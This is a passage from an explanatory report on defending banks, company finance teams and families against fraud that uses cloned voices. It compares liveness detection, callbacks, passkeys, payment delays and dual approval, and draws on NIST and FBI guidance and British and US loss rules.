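Pindrop's conclusion is strongest for a company whose voice authentication could be fooled by a good clone. In Pindrop's 2024 figures, its voice authentication alone identified 88% of deepfakes and its liveness detection identified 98.3%, which supports adding a separate check. These are Pindrop's own results, but the difference is plausible because the two products test for different things.

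Detection also makes sense in phone menus, where no employee hears the caller. Software can score every spoken call in a fraction of a second, and a company can then search thousands of calls for clusters of synthetic voices that follow the same script.

For most contact centers, though, synthetic voices account for only a small share of fraud. If AI fraud made up 4% to 8% of fraud against Pindrop's customers at the end of 2025, a perfect detector of AI fraud would have missed at least 92% of cases. Detection will become more valuable if AI fraud's share keeps growing, but a company that buys only a liveness detector today would still be exposed to most fraud.

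Detection software can therefore fairly be called a "missing layer" only if the company already has a good way to verify callers and needs to protect it from cloned voices. If the company still relies on security questions and one-time passcodes, an alert would only send the suspicious caller back to checks that human fraudsters already pass.

A company can find out how much a detector would help by testing it on its own calls before letting it affect customers. Podonos also recommends a trial on a representative sample of the buyer's traffic. The sample must be large because, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1,000 honest calls would produce about five false alerts, too few to distinguish the claimed rate from one twice as high. A sample of 10,000 would produce about 50. To measure misses, staff could place test calls over ordinary phone lines with current speech engines, and play some of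 the voices through a loudspeaker. The vendor shouldn't know in advance which engines they will use.

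## Choosing identity checks that do not depend on the voice

Most contact centers identify callers by security questions (KBA), one-time passwords (OTPs) and the phone number the call comes from, not by voice. Human fraudsters already get past all three, so replacing these checks would stop more fraud than detecting synthetic voices would. The best replacements work equally well against a human impostor, a bot and a perfect voice clone.

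### How often the current checks fail

In its 2025 report, Pindrop reported that callers passed knowledge-based authentication (KBA) in 53% of 2,490 fraud calls to ten financial institutions. The rate ranged from 9% at the best institutions to 90% at the worst, so the choice of questions probably makes a large difference. A simple average of the ten rates is 46%, which suggests that the 53% gives more weight to institutions with more calls.

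Pindrop examined 8,618 confirmed fraud calls at a single institution and reported that more than 1,300 callers passed the one-time passcode (OTP) check, a success rate of 22%. But 1,300 is about 15% of 8,618. The 22% would be right if the institution had asked only about 5,900 of the callers for a code, but Pindrop doesn't mention this.

About one in six fraud calls in another Pindrop sample involved a manipulated caller ID. Some fraudsters "spoof" a number, making a false one appear on the bank's screen. Others take over the customer's real number by persuading the mobile carrier to move it to a new SIM card (a SIM swap) or by transferring it to another carrier (porting). Taking over a number lets the fraudster receive calls and texts sent to it, which spoofing does not.

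These rates may make the checks look worse than they are, because they cover only confirmed fraud. A caller who fails a question and hangs up may never be counted, while a successful theft usually is once the customer complains.

Few of these failures can have depended on AI, because most fraudsters in Pindrop's 2024 data spoke in their own voices. At that year's fraud rate, about 1,670 in a million calls would be fraudulent. If all of those callers were asked security questions, about 885 would pass. If 4% to 8% of the fraudulent calls used AI voices, a perfect AI-voice detector would catch only 67 to 134 of them.

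Requiring both KBA and an OTP would let through about 12% of fraudsters if the chances of passing each were independent. The true figure is probably higher because a well-prepared fraudster is more likely to pass both, as the man who phoned the Midwest credit union did.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Check | What an impostor must defeat | Cost to honest people | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
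| Calling back on the number on file | The customer's phone line | A second call and perhaps a wait | The fraudster has taken over the number, or changed it on file earlier |
| Confirmation in a logged-in app or with a passkey | The customer's device and its lock | A few taps, if they have the device | The fraudster talks the customer into approving, or the customer has lost the device |
| Approval by two people | Two employees who check separately | Staff time | The second person relies on the first |
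| Payment delay | Any check made before the money leaves | Late payments | Nobody uses the time to check |
| Limits on what the phone menu reveals | The login that protects the information | An extra step to hear a balance | The fraudster gets the information elsewhere |
| Voice authentication with liveness detection | The voice match and the detector | Almost none | The detector misses a good clone |

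A perfect voice clone directly defeats only the voice match in the last row. It helps with the other checks only if the fraudster uses it to persuade someone to skip the check or approve the request.

**Callbacks** work because the bank chooses the number. They can be hard to complete because roughly 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, according to surveys cited by ABA Banking Journal (2026), though a customer who has just asked for a callback is presumably more likely to pick up. Callbacks also teach customers to trust calls that appear to come from their bank. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association, describes a survey of 14 large banks in which two reported that 40% of the calls that appeared to come from their numbers were spoofed. It is safer to let the customer phone back on the number printed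 on their card and quote a reference.

**Passkeys** replace a password or code with a pair of digital keys. The private key stays with the customer, usually on a phone or computer, and the bank stores the matching public key. To log in, the customer unlocks the device with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the device uses the private key to sign a random challenge from the bank. The signature works only for the bank's real web address, so a fake website can't use it, and the customer has no code to read out to a scammer. Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, points out in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* that a deepfake can imitate a voice, face or ID card but can't yet forge this kind of cryptography.

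A passkey protects the login but not a phone call, which is a separate connection. One fraudster could phone the bank pretending to be the customer while a second phones the customer pretending to be the bank. When the bank's agent sends a request to the app, the second fraudster asks the customer to approve it. The app can make this harder by stating exactly what change was requested and warning the customer to reject it if someone else started the call. A bank can also let customers start calls from inside the app after logging in, which ties the call to the right account.

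**Payment delays** give people time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that this time matters more than a small improvement in detection, because some scammers posing as executives get a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They cite a survey in which 22% of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% a year earlier.

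The British evidence for delays is weaker. Cases in which scammers tricked people into sending money fell by 20% in 2024, after banks invested in ways to interrupt suspicious payments. But banks also improved detection and monitoring, so the fall doesn't show how much delays helped. Cases rose again in 2025. A delay also achieves little if the victim stays convinced, as the finance director in Singapore did until after he had paid.

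A bank that holds a payment has to tell the customer why. American banks file confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Treasury, and staff may worry that discussing a suspicion would reveal one. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and four banking regulators addressed that worry in September 2026 in their *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). According to *Regulators Clarify*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks can discuss suspected fraud with customers without breaking the confidentiality rules, and the statement doesn't change existing law.

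**Phone menus** should reveal nothing about an account, including whether it exists, until the caller has logged in or confirmed their identity some other way. Many systems limit failed attempts per account, but that wouldn't have stopped the caller who tested more than 400 Social Security numbers at a regional bank, because each belonged to a different person. The bank would also have needed to limit how many people's information a caller could check from one phone number. Fraudsters can get around that limit by changing phone numbers, so hiding the information is the stronger defense.

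**Voice authentication** is the easiest check for honest callers, and Pindrop's version also examines the device and the caller's behavior. In 2024, calls averaged 534 seconds when agents had to ask all their security questions and 507 seconds when the caller's voice, device and behavior matched a stored profile. The gap may partly reflect differences between the callers. Pindrop also recommends replacing one-time passcodes with checks on the device alone, which would not depend on the voice. Device checks can still fail if an honest customer buys a new phone or a fraudster steals a customer's phone.

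### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bans voice as a biometric in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025): "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The guidelines allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only in combination with a physical device or key. NIST wrote the guidelines for online government services, so they don't bind a bank's contact center, but they are a useful standard for judging one.

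Several of its other rules apply to the checks that banks use on calls:

- OTPs are not "phishing-resistant", because a customer can pass the code to an impostor. Passkeys can be.
- An organization that sends codes by text or phone call must offer an alternative, explain the risks and plan for a replacement. Before sending a code, it should look for signs of a SIM swap or porting.
- Codes sent by email are not acceptable for logging in.
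- A prompt that the user only has to approve is no longer acceptable, because attackers can send prompts until the user gives in. The user must instead transfer a code between the device and the login session.
- Changing the phone number that receives codes counts as adding a new way to log in, and needs the same care.

NIST's ban conflicts with Pindrop's 2025 report, which calls voice authentication "more critical than ever". A bank could reasonably use a voice match to save time on low-risk requests, such as asking about branch hours or having a statement sent to the address on file. It should not use a voice match to authorize a password reset or a payment.

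The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) warns customers not to trust caller ID and tells them to hang up, look up the bank's number and call it themselves. It adds that companies generally don't contact customers to ask for a one-time passcode. This is harder to remember if the customer's own bank asks for a code whenever they phone, because they get used to reading codes aloud, which is dangerous on a call they received. Confirming in the app instead avoids teaching that habit.

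The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends finding a number independently and calling the person back, and suggests that families agree on a secret word. It also tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a cloned voice "can sound nearly identical". The FBI repeated that advice in July 2026. Calling back is a much better recommendation than listening closely, given how poorly people did in listening tests.

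Bank regulators have been less specific about AI. Qasim, a bank examiner, writes in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* that US regulators apply "broad, principles-based" frameworks to it. FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes in November 2024, and American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* noted particular concern about banks that identify customers by voice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partnership to help financial services firms address Gen AI-related cyber risks* argues that regulators must update or clarify their rules before banks will feel comfortable adopting passkeys.

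### Who bears the loss

In both the United States and Britain, the answer depends mainly on whether the fraudster or the victim ordered the payment.

If a fraudster gets into an American consumer's account and moves money electronically, the federal Regulation E generally makes the bank bear most of the loss, provided the customer reports it promptly. This applies even if a scammer tricked the customer into revealing a code. The rule doesn't cover wire transfers or some one-off transfers that a caller orders from an agent by phone. For wires, state law generally makes the bank responsible for an unauthorized order unless the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. Customers who send the money themselves usually have no right to a refund, even if a scammer deceived them.

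British banks must generally refund payments the customer didn't authorize. Since October 2024, they have also had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for most domestic bank transfers that scammers trick them into making, up to £85,000 a claim. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud.

A parent who sends money to a fake kidnapper by domestic bank transfer would therefore have a much better chance of a refund in Britain than in the United States. A large company whose clerk obeys a fake chief financial officer (CFO) would normally bear the loss in either country.

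Insurance may not cover losses from voice fraud. *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026) describes a US regulator's warning that insurers have tightened their requirements, and that a bank can lose its coverage if it doesn't follow every condition in its policy. If those conditions include a callback and an employee skips it because the voice sounded right, the bank could lose its insurance claim as well as the payment.

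### An agent asked to reset an account

Suppose an impostor calls a bank with a customer's stolen personal data and a perfect clone of her voice. The impostor tells the agent that she has lost her phone and can't log in, then asks for a new password and a new phone number on file.

1. The agent listens to the request. The clone gains very little, because the agent has never met the customer. If the bank uses voice authentication, the clone passes the voice match, and only a liveness detector might stop it.
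2. The agent asks security questions. The clone doesn't help, but the stolen data does. The agent should treat correct answers as a reason to continue, not as proof of identity.
3. The agent asks her to confirm the change with a passkey on another device, such as a laptop. The impostor can't do this, however good the voice is. A real customer with a laptop could finish here.
4. The caller says she has no other device and needs money today. A clone may now help her sound sincere, as would any persuasive voice. The bank's software should therefore prevent the agent from making an exception.
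5. The agent refuses to reset the account during the call and offers slower routes. The customer can use a recovery code she saved earlier, show identification at a branch, or wait for a code by post at an address that hasn't recently changed. The clone is no use for any of these.

After any reset, the bank should send a notice to the old phone number and email address, and block large transfers for a day or two. This gives the real customer time to object if an impostor has passed the identity checks.

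This procedure is hardest on an honest customer who has lost her only device. The bank can freeze her account at once to protect her while she waits. It needs much less proof for a freeze than for a reset, because an impostor can't steal anything by freezing an account.

Company IT help desks face similar requests. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, describes a caller who uses an executive's cloned voice and claims to urgently need access to a locked account. A cloned voice is more useful to a scammer here than at a bank, because help desk staff may recognize the executive's voice and be reluctant to refuse. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) warns that scammers already use cloned voices to persuade employees to grant access to internal systems. The help desk can follow the same steps as a bank,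 but call back on the number in the staff directory and ask the caller to visit the office instead of a branch.

### A finance clerk told by the "CFO" to pay

The company's CFO appears to phone a clerk and order a $480,000 payment for a confidential acquisition, to be sent to a new account within the hour.

| What the clerk does | What a perfect clone gains |
|---|---|
| Writes down the amount and account, then ends the call | Credibility, and a chance to make the clerk feel rude for hanging up |
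| Calls the CFO on the number in the company directory | Nothing, unless the fraudsters control that phone |
| If the CFO doesn't answer, waits or contacts the deputy named in the payment policy | Nothing, unless the clerk gives in to pressure |
| Confirms the account with the recipient, on a number from earlier dealings or an independent source | Nothing |
| Sends the request to a second approver, who contacts the CFO separately | A second person to deceive, if the approver accepts an incoming call as proof |
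| Releases the payment only after both checks and any delay for new accounts | Nothing |

If the CFO didn't make the request, the clerk rejects it at the second step and alerts the bank and the security team. If the request was genuine, the company has lost a few minutes, or a few hours if the CFO was on a plane.

The callback is still necessary when the employee knows the CFO well. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer ordered by a caller using a synthetic voice, even though the manager had spoken to the real executive before.

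A video meeting is not a safe substitute either. According to Deloitte's *Trust under Pressure*, the Arup employee in Hong Kong was skeptical and asked for the video call as a check. In other accounts, the scammers proposed it. Either way, the scammers controlled the call, so the employee couldn't use it to confirm who had sent the request.

U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* recommends that no one person be able to request, approve and execute a transfer. Its advice to confirm a request by calling a known number is sound. It suggests company email as an alternative, but that is riskier because fraudsters who have broken into the CFO's mailbox could answer the message.

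Two approvers help only if they check independently. If both attend the same fake meeting, or the second approves because the first seems confident, the fraudsters can get both approvals with a single deception. The payment software should also enforce the two-approver rule, so that a clerk pressured by an urgent request can't bypass it.

### A parent called by a "child" in trouble

A mother hears her daughter crying on the phone. The daughter says she has caused a car accident and been arrested. A man who claims to be her lawyer takes over, asks for $9,000 in bail and tells the mother not to contact anyone.

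A perfect voice clone is most effective in this case, because the mother knows the voice and is frightened. She should assume she can't tell whether the voice is real. The name or number on her screen doesn't prove who is calling either, since scammers can spoof it.

A mother who gets a suspicious call in her daughter's voice can best check it by hanging up and calling her daughter's usual number. Scammers who have cloned the voice still can't answer the daughter's phone unless they have taken over her number or stolen the device. If the caller claims to be a kidnapper and forbids the mother to hang up, she can use another phone or ask someone nearby to reach her daughter.

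If the daughter doesn't answer, that proves nothing, since she may be asleep or in class. The mother can try her daughter's friends or workplace, and call the police station or court on a number she looks up herself. The cloned voice doesn't affect what those people tell her, though it can make waiting for their answers more painful.

A secret family word is useful during a call because copying a voice doesn't reveal it. It should not be a pet's name or anything else the family has posted online. A frightened child may forget the word, so a wrong answer doesn't prove the call is fake. The right answer isn't enough to justify a payment either, because someone may have tricked the child into revealing the word.

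The mother should send nothing until she has reached her daughter or the authorities have confirmed the arrest. If she has already paid, she should call her bank immediately and ask it to stop or recall the transfer, even if she isn't sure the call was fraudulent.
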